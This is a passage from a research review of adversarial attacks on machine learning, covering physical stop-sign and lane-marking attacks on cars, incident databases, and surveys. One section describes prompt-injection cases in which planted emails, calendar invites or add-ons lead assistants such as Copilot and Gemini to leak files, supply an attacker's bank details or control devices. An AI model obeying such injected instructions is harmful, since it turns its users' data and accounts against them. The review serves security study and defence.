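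| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

With only 15 positions, one photograph changes the measured success rate by almost seven percentage points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 82%. Some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the art-covered sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. However, four of the graffiti stickers' five failures came at 5 feet, where a correct reading would be too late to help a car stop.

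Manual cropping helped the attack most. Someone on the team cropped each image to the sign before it reached the classifier, so the classifier never had to find the sign in a street scene. With looser, partly random crops, the abstract-art stickers made LISA-CNN output the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 60%. Counting all wrong answers, the classifiers still failed in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

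In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that the cropping undermined the whole result. They ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt team's pictures. Both found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A tight crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box, which is usually a little off, so the pattern falls in a slightly different place each time. Lu and colleagues saw no particular threat in fooling a classifier that works on already cropped pictures, because no car needs one. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

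Within two months, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) described a video in which YOLO v2 found a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then reported the share of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They had designed the patterns on YOLO v2, so their Faster R-CNN results measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

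| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Lu and colleagues were right that the first stickers did not fool detectors, but later attacks soon did. The new figures are harder to interpret than the 2017 ones because there is no comparable rate for an unaltered sign. Detections also counted only if Faster R-CNN's confidence score was at least 80%, so a frame with a score of 79% counted as a success for the attack.

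Distance is the more serious problem. Each recording began 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, which is about half the stopping distance of a car braking gently from 25 mph. The car should already be braking by then, so the test can't show whether the detector would have found the sign in time. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked the detector in isolation and list moving vehicles among the open questions.

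They also tried the reverse, an appearing attack. With patterned stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They call this result preliminary.

### Lane markings and a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a test with stickers on the road surface. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers by the lane markings it detects, took the stickers into account and drove the car into the lane for oncoming traffic. People often confuse this test with the stop-sign experiments, but it involved no road sign. It is stronger evidence of danger than those experiments because it was a closed-loop test, in which the stickers changed how a production car drove. However, the post describes a demonstration and gives no success rate.

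Tencent Keen Security Lab also had root access to the Autopilot computer, according to the technical paper behind the post. Most people wouldn't have this full control of the software. The lab used the same access to steer the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver hadn't switched Autopilot on. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need stickers, though root access may have been necessary only for designing them. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack in updates in 2017 and 2018.

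The lab had first tried to make the car lose a real lane line. Technology Times quotes the lab's conclusion that it was "difficult for an attacker to deploy some unobtrusive markings" that would hide the line from a moving Tesla. Adding a false line took three small stickers. This is easier because a false line has to fool the camera only briefly, while a real one must stay hidden all the way along the road.

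Tesla said the lane result was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. This reasonably describes how Autopilot is meant to work, but it is less reassuring as a safety argument because a car that drifts towards oncoming traffic may leave an inattentive driver very little time to react. Experts interviewed for FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought the test raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

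### Published attacks on four production cars

Before 2024, few researchers had tried printed sign attacks on commercial vehicles. Each group used only one vehicle model, and one group didn't name theirs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Wang had also led the 2023 simulator study of stop-sign attacks.

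The four cars, which the paper calls C1 to C4, were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The team agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but published a list of five models that includes all four: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both.

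The team focused on hiding attacks and chose the three that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt's team), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. On the research models used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published rates, and the rebuilt SIB did considerably better than its published rate.

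Nobody outside the manufacturers knows what models the cars run, so the team designed every pattern on a substitute model, either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN. Three attacks on two substitutes gave six altered signs for each of the five recognition functions, or 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times on the roof of an empty car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving past it at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All five functions recognised the unaltered signs every time.

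| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The 18.9% for RP2 is the outdoor sticker result on Faster R-CNN from 2018. RP2 had the lowest of the three published rates but worked on a production car. FTE had the highest and didn't work on any of those tested, although the FTE paper had reported success on a car it didn't name. Transfer rates between research models were therefore almost useless for predicting which attack would work on which car.

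Both successful attacks were against C2's stop-sign function, and in both the car missed the sign in all three runs. The same car's speed limit function resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms, or may still use an older model design, but they couldn't inspect the system to check. They reported the results to all four manufacturers.

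An exact binomial calculation shows that three failures in a row rule out only success rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. An attack that works on half of all approaches has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues write that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never varied, but the binomial calculation doesn't require variation. The 28 unsuccessful combinations together are much better evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars.

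The paper also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes all five brands on the list, though the team tested only four, and counts every vehicle each brand sold. Without the untested brand, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was, and even that range assumes that all of a brand's cars used the same software.

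### Spatial memorization

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, a feature that the research on sign attacks had overlooked. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, and ordinary trackers don't do it. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there every time. C1 didn't keep the stop sign in any of the runs.

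This makes hiding a sign much harder. In a simplified case, a car has 20 separate chances to detect a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign with a probability of 0.9 each time. The car stores the sign after a single detection, so the attack must succeed all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. With the same probability of 0.9 per attempt, it would almost never fail all 20 times. Even with a probability of 0.1, it would succeed on about 88% of approaches.

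The calculation assumes that the 20 moments are independent, but neighbouring frames on a road are not independent. If the 20 moments were equivalent to four independent ones, the hiding attack would succeed 66% of the time.

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a pair of metrics that need only a research model. They divide the distance d over which the model can normally detect the sign into n equal ranges and measure the attack's average success per frame in each. If v is the car's speed and t the time it takes to store a sign, the car has d/(vt) opportunities to store it. The system-level success rates are then

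SysHA = ∏ (f_i)^(d/(nvt)) for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − g_i)^(d/(nvt)) for appearing,

where f_i and g_i are the hiding and appearing attacks' success rates in range i, and ∏ means multiplying over all n ranges.

For RP2 on YOLO v2, the model it was designed for, the team measured success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% in six successive 5-metre ranges, an average of 56.8%. At 25 mph and with a storage time of one second, the car has 2.7 opportunities to detect the sign over the 30 metres, so the exponent is 0.45 and SysHA is about 10%. With a storage time of half a second, SysHA falls to about 1%. These values are low because the sign is too easy to detect between 5 and 10 metres. Since the storage time is unknown, the paper averages over values from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

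| Hiding attack | Model used in the original paper: per frame | SysHA | Six other models: per frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The new metric, SysHA, is also harder to inflate. In the 2023 simulator study, YOLO v2 missed even unaltered signs beyond 20 metres. If it did so here too, the near-perfect scores in the last two ranges cannot be credited to RP2, and its average over the other four is only 35%. Dropping the last two ranges barely changes SysHA, because they only multiply it by a factor close to 1.

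Appearing attacks, by contrast, succeed more often over a whole approach than their per-frame success rates suggest. SIB has both a hiding and an appearing version. On the model it was designed for, the appearing version has a system-level success rate, measured over a whole approach, of 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding version, even though the hiding version's per-frame rate was about three times as high. On the six other models, the system-level rates are 64.2% and 12.4%. A refinement from the SIB paper raised the per-frame success rate of RP2's appearing attack by 22 percentage points, but raised the system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

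Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason why the published attacks did so badly on the cars. The average SysHA on the six other models, 12.6%, is far closer to 6.67% than to 51.6%. But the results for the cars don't fit this explanation well. C1 had no such memory for stop signs and still resisted all six attacks, while C2 had one and did not resist them all. With a success rate of 12.6%, some attacks should also have succeeded in one run out of three, but none did. The differences between the commercial models and the research models on which the team designed the patterns may matter more.

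If a car has this memory, testing at 5 mph makes the attack harder. The approach from 50 metres takes 22 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. An attack that has a 0.9 probability of hiding the sign in each second would succeed on about 9% of approaches at the lower speed and 62% at the higher one. In the PASS simulator, where the tracker dropped the sign after two seconds, a low speed helped the attacker. A slow, safe test can therefore exaggerate or understate the danger, depending on how the car stores what it detects.

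### False signs and false distances

If appearing attacks are the easier kind, production cars should be more vulnerable to them, and one later test suggests that they are. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make pictures that look to people like logos or street art but that detectors report as road signs. Such a picture could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker wouldn't have to touch a real sign.

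The picture shouldn't look like a sign to people, because a detector that reports a recognisable stop sign hasn't made much of a mistake. In the team's user study, 68% of participants identified pictures from an earlier generator-based method as real signs. That method often left the word "STOP" in the image. DiffSign tries to keep such features out, whereas the signs in the CHAI experiments worked because the model could read them.

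Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests at different distances, angles and light levels. Against the sign recognition systems of two production vehicle brands, the attack made the systems report a false sign 97% of the time, across two types of sign and several positions. That is far higher than the hiding attacks' 6.67%, but the two teams may not have used the same cars, and both samples are small, with two brands here and four in the hiding tests. The paper's 100% rate of unnecessary emergency stops comes from simulated driving in PASS, not from the two production systems.

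Cars with two cameras side by side can also misjudge distance. A stereo system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance is Z = fB/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a fence 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. If its bars are 5 pixels apart in the image, the software may match a bar with its neighbour and measure a shift of 20 or 10 pixels. The fence then appears to be 15 or 30 metres away.

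University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern of light onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small patch of the pattern could be enough to cause the error.

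The university's account, published on 22 September, describes tests with a real vehicle and sensors at a closed facility. It gives no success rates and leaves unclear whether a moving car braked, so for now the result is best treated as a test of the perception system. The paper is due at a security conference in November. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so a manufacturer would have to deal with the weakness even if nobody ever attacked a car this way. Her team has developed changes for both kinds of software, including one that recognises repeated patterns and stops a conventional algorithm from choosing the wrong match.

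### How far the results carry

One success on a production car is enough to prove that an attack can work. Keen Lab proved it for lane keeping in one version of Tesla's software, and Wang and colleagues for one car's stop-sign display. The 28 unsuccessful combinations prove much less, because they used patterns designed for research models. An attacker who owns the same type of car as the target could try a pattern, check the display and adjust the pattern, as in the adaptive attacks that broke a series of image defences. Nobody has published such a test on a range of cars, so the 6.67% success rate applies only to patterns taken straight from the literature, and a patient attacker might do considerably better.

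The results also go out of date, since a software update might remove a weakness within weeks or introduce the same one in another car. Keen Lab named the software version it attacked, 2018.6.1. Wang and colleagues give model years but don't name the car that failed. This protects its owners until the manufacturer fixes the weakness, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the manufacturer ever did.

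The four-car test measured dashboard warnings, and the paper doesn't report what any car's brakes did. A driver who sees a stop sign will normally stop whether or not the display shows it. The test also isolated the camera, because no map contains a sign that researchers have just put up on a car park roof. On a public road, map data might let a car register a stop sign that a sticker had hidden from its camera. Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that 12 of the 13 brands with camera-based sign recognition combine camera and map data.

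A more informative test would use a car that brakes for signs by itself, driven at 25 mph or more on a closed track. Researchers would include an unaltered sign for comparison and publish the car's software version. In the Keen Lab test, the car acted on what its camera detected, but the lab altered lane markings rather than signs. The evidence on braking for stop signs still comes from simulators.

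## Incident records, surveys and the harms seen so far

Simulators and road tests show what researchers can make a system do. The main public collections that record what attackers have done are the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, though both also contain a lot of other material.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database gathers news stories and other reports of harm or near-harm blamed on an AI system. Journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reported flaws. In March 2026, the database held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

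Incidents in the database don't have to involve an attacker. They include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm blamed for a "flash crash" and a wrongful arrest after a face recognition match. Attacks are hard to separate from accidents because contributors don't have to record whether anyone meant to cause the harm, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that they fill in the optional fields inconsistently. Most reports have only basic facts, such as the date, the system and who was harmed.

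ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. MITRE, the US organisation that runs it, rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly updates and a new process for outsiders to propose cases.

MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. An exercise is normally an attack by researchers or a company's own testers. In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 37 of the 51 case studies numbered 0 to 26 and 42 to 65 are exercises and 14 are incidents. None of the 51 involves a vehicle.

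Six of the 14 incidents weren't attacks on a model either. Four were ordinary security failures: a badly configured code repository at the face recognition company Clearview AI, a malicious package in a test version of PyTorch, computing clusters left open to the internet, and a fake email tool for AI agents. An outside researcher found the Clearview problem. In two others, attackers used a language model to write commands for their malware or to pass commands to it. The other eight include the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported.

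This mixture makes totals misleading. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis that found 500 adversarial attacks in a dataset named after ATLAS. But by the end of March 2026, MITRE had numbered its case studies only up to 56, so the 500 can't all be documented ATLAS cases.

Both collections also miss attacks that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet. Anyone can report an incident to a separate MITRE scheme, but Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* says that a community of collaborators receives the data in protected and anonymised form. Those collaborators may therefore know of attacks that the public does not. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that ATLAS covers AI agents and multimodal attacks incompletely. MITRE has since added many techniques for agents, so that criticism is partly out of date.

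### The two cases in the Infosys study

Ahmed and colleagues support their warnings about harm with two cases from the road. In the first, they write, researchers in 2017 put stickers on road signs and made Tesla's Autopilot mistake a stop sign for a yield sign or ignore it. They cite *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a paper about identifying the method used to make an adversarial image. That paper mentions Tesla only in a list of earlier demonstrations and cites Tencent Keen's 2019 work, in which the stickers were on the road surface. The 2017 date and the stop sign match the experiment by Eykholt's team, which didn't involve a Tesla. Ahmed and colleagues seem to have merged the two, and there is no good evidence that the attack they describe happened.

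The second case was a real accident, but it had no attacker. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into another lane. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it minutes later. Neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the software had wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. Waymo began updating its cars that December and filed a recall the following February (Waymo, 2024). The recall covered 444 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024).

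Ahmed and colleagues attribute the collisions to the car's perception system, although Waymo's account describes an error in prediction, a later step. They suggest that an attacker could make such errors worse with camouflage or decoys, but the accident isn't evidence for that scenario. The AI Incident Database classifies the collisions as unintentional in *Incident 640*. A computer made that classification, and the entry's summary describes the cars as hitting the tow truck instead of the pickup, so entries are worth checking against their sources.

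### Attacks that people carried out

The table lists the remaining hostile cases from those MITRE entries, without the distillation campaigns.

| Date | Target | Method | Reported harm | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay, a Microsoft chatbot | Coordinated abusive messages | Offensive posts; withdrawn within 24 hours | Microsoft |
| From 2018 | Face check at Shanghai's tax office | Hijacked camera | $77 million | Ant Group's security team |
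| 2020 | VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service | Altered copies of one ransomware family | None established | McAfee |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | ID.me identity check | Forged licences and wigs | At least $3.4 million | ID.me; criminal conviction |
| December 2024 | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Stolen logins and tools to bypass safeguards | Sexual images made without consent | Microsoft, which sued |
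| June 2025 | Malware scanners that use language models | Prompt injection inside malware | None; it failed in tests | Check Point |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q coding assistant | Destructive instruction in an official release | None; an error stopped it | Amazon |

The ID.me case has the strongest evidence, because it ended in a prison sentence of six years and nine months for this and another fraud. The man used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits in California. He obtained forged driving licences with the victims' details and photographs of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The system correctly matched the two faces, but it failed because it accepted the forged licence. He filed at least 180 claims, and although only dozens were approved, he made an average of about $19,000 per claim filed.

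In the Shanghai case, two people got past the tax system's face check, set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients. In a fact sheet, MITRE calls this an "adversarial attack" that caused losses of over $77 million. The term fits in the broad sense, since the pair deliberately gave the system false input, but they used a hijacked camera rather than computed changes to an image. The case study's source for the loss figure is a newspaper article, not a court record.

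Criminals have tried to evade spam filters and malware scanners for over 20 years, yet the best-known cases in ATLAS are exercises. In 2019, researchers found that adding a certain string of text to the end of a malicious file made Cylance's scanner pass it. Others built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to write messages that the real filter let through. Both attacks worked on commercial products, but neither is evidence that a criminal did the same.

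The case titled "VirusTotal Poisoning" is weaker evidence of poisoning than its title suggests. McAfee noticed a sudden rush of samples from one ransomware family, all compiled at the same time and some unable to run. Somebody had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants. That could have been an attempt to corrupt the training data of malware scanners, but nobody identified the person or showed that any scanner became less accurate.

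Poisoned feedback is better documented. Tay learned from conversations with the public, and a group of users taught it to repeat abuse. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described spammers who tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is first-hand evidence of poisoning for profit, but only Google could check it, and he gave no figure for the damage.

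### Prompt injection in 2025 and 2026

Both hostile prompt injections in the table failed. The malware contained text meant to make an AI scanner declare the file harmless, but Check Point found that the text had no effect on the models it tested. The malware also looked unfinished.

Someone used an access token with too many permissions to add code to the Amazon Q assistant's official extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an AI agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July 2025 and had withdrawn it by 25 July. A syntax error kept the code from running, which may have saved many customers' data.

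Some people have also used prompt injection for minor personal gain. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 research preprints from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper. Nobody knows whether the instructions changed any review.

The exercises in ATLAS had more serious effects:

- In 2025, researchers found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search a user's files and send what it found to an outsider. The user didn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.
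- In August 2025, researchers put instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. After the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant could delete appointments, operate lights and a boiler, or start a video call that showed the user to the attacker.
- In January 2026, a researcher published an add-on containing a prompt injection for ClawdBot, an AI assistant now called OpenClaw. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. It only displayed a warning, but it could have installed malware.

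These exercises are closer to real harm than most of the tests on road signs, because the researchers attacked finished products through channels that strangers can use, and the third case affected ordinary users. None led to a confirmed loss. A fake email tool for AI agents did copy users' messages to an attacker in September 2025, but its code added a hidden recipient to every email and didn't need to deceive the model.

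### Claims about vehicles, medicine and finance

| Sector | Claimed harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | A car misses an altered stop sign and drives on | Experiment, in simulators |
| Vehicles | Stickers steer a car into the oncoming lane | Experiment, on one production car |
| Vehicles | Waymo cars hit a towed pickup | Event, but no attack |
| Medicine | An altered scan leads to a wrong diagnosis | Experiment, on stored images |
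| Medicine | A doctor alters records so that an insurer's model pays | Scenario |
| Medicine | A poisoned chatbot gives dangerous advice | Experiment |
| Finance | A fraudster passes an identity check | Event, with losses |
| Finance | An assistant supplies a criminal's bank details | Experiment, on a commercial product |
| Finance | An attack on a bank causes unauthorised transfers | Scenario |

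The case for expecting adversarial attacks in medicine rests mainly on motive. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point out that some US doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes to get higher payments. If an insurer used a model to approve claims, a doctor could look for a combination of defensible codes that the model would approve. The paper's examples are an altered picture of a harmless mole, which a model classified as malignant, and a reworded patient note, which changed a model's estimate of the risk of opioid abuse. The motive is convincing because the billing fraud exists, but a doctor who can already choose the codes has little reason to alter the pixels of a scan.

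Newer experiments attack language models. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to make harmful statements but did as well as an unpoisoned model on standard medical tests. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tried 594 attacks on four commercial models and found all four vulnerable to instructions placed in or beside medical images. Neither experiment involved patient care. None of the 51 ATLAS cases involves an attack on a diagnosis, and the Infosys X-ray test also used stored images.

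The largest confirmed losses are in finance, broadly defined, and came from people using false identities to collect public money or issue invoices. In the best experiment, in August 2024, the security company Zenity sent a planted email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's instead and made the answer look properly sourced. The user would still have had to send the money, and a company that confirms new bank details by phone would probably have caught the fraud. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack on a bank that leads to unauthorised transfers and stolen data, but they don't cite a case, and such an attack need not involve a model.

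### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal attacks that victims don't make public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems, and poisoning was the attack that worried them most. The sample wasn't random, so the proportion may not hold for organisations in general. The interviews also covered readiness and worry, not the number of attacks.

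Kathrin Grosse and her colleagues have done the most sustained work. In a 2022 study led by Lukas Bieringer, 15 practitioners described how they thought about attacks on their systems, and they often confused threats to the model with ordinary security problems. In any later survey, a respondent who reports an "attack on AI" may therefore mean a stolen password. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), the group surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had experienced or feared. It found no organisational characteristic that predicted exposure to a threat, though a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

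The group's next survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six common attacks. Every attack's assumptions fitted some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more information than an outsider would. The paper thanks the MLOps community, a network of machine learning engineers, for its support. People who answer a survey through such a network probably know and care more about security than most of their colleagues.

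Newer industry surveys report very different rates of AI breaches. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, reported in 2024 that 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the previous year. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives 13% for breaches of AI models or applications, in a sample of 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach. Nearly all of that 13% lacked proper controls on access to their AI. The gap probably comes largely from how the surveys defined a breach and chose their respondents. Neither figure is an estimate of how often adversarial examples or poisoning occur.

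### Why attackers seldom need gradients

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry argued that criminals use simple tactics against machine learning and that companies therefore give defences against gradient attacks a low priority. In one of their case studies, phishing pages that had given a commercial detector trouble used tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack.

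The ATLAS incidents fit this view, since MITRE doesn't describe any of the 14 as using a computed perturbation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. They also can't change the features of network traffic freely, because many of them depend on each other. According to the paper, simple, blind changes to the traffic are the most practical attack.

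An attacker also has to pay for a substitute model, queries and skilled labour, and will do so only if the expected gain exceeds that of an easier method. The ID.me fraudster, for example, used wigs and forged licences. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have options besides adversarial examples. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign. Prompt injection is cheap by comparison, because the attacker writes ordinary sentences and can send the same message to thousands of people.

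However, a model that resists gradient-based attacks can still be attacked in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace the gradient with fuzzing, a random search similar to SimBA's. A criminal with a copy of the scanner can run such a search overnight.

The main objection to Apruzzese's argument is that nobody may be looking for gradient attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks go unreported or come to light only after a system is in use. A misread image doesn't show how someone made it, and attackers who use a substitute model compute the gradients on their own computers. If victims recognise and report only 1% of such attacks, there could be nearly 300 attacks and still a 5% chance of no report. If they report half, five attacks would almost certainly produce at least one report.

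Dotter and colleagues tested whether an investigator could identify the attack method from an adversarial image. They trained a classifier to distinguish FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images made from CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier was right 50% to 78% of the time, depending on the network attacked and the norm, compared with 33% for guessing. But the team gave it only images already known to be adversarial and made with one of those three methods. An investigator at a company would first have to find the attacked image among millions of ordinary ones. The team also wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before attackers used these techniques to cause real harm.

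The objection is stronger in some fields than in others. Email companies examine the many messages their filters miss, so they would probably have noticed if attackers commonly used gradients. Few people check a car's missed detections for tampering unless there is a crash. The absence of reports is therefore decent evidence that such attacks are rare in spam and phishing, but only weak evidence that they are rare against cameras.

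### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must protect them against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so standards bodies and regulators will have to decide what is appropriate.

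These duties don't apply yet. According to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025.

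The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't closely match the record of harm. It excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so a face check like ID.me's probably wouldn't count as high-risk biometrics. Ordinary spam filters aren't on the list either.

Article 15 mostly doesn't apply to cars either, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules, which will have to take the Act's requirements into account. The main security rule for vehicles, UN Regulation 155, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, reduce them and test whether their measures work. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States doesn't apply it.

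Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, mostly threats to servers, communications, software updates and data stored in the vehicle. It doesn't name printed patterns or projected light, although a manufacturer's own risk assessment could cover them. Manufacturers must also monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish those reports, so an authority could learn of an attack on a car's camera without the case reaching a public database.
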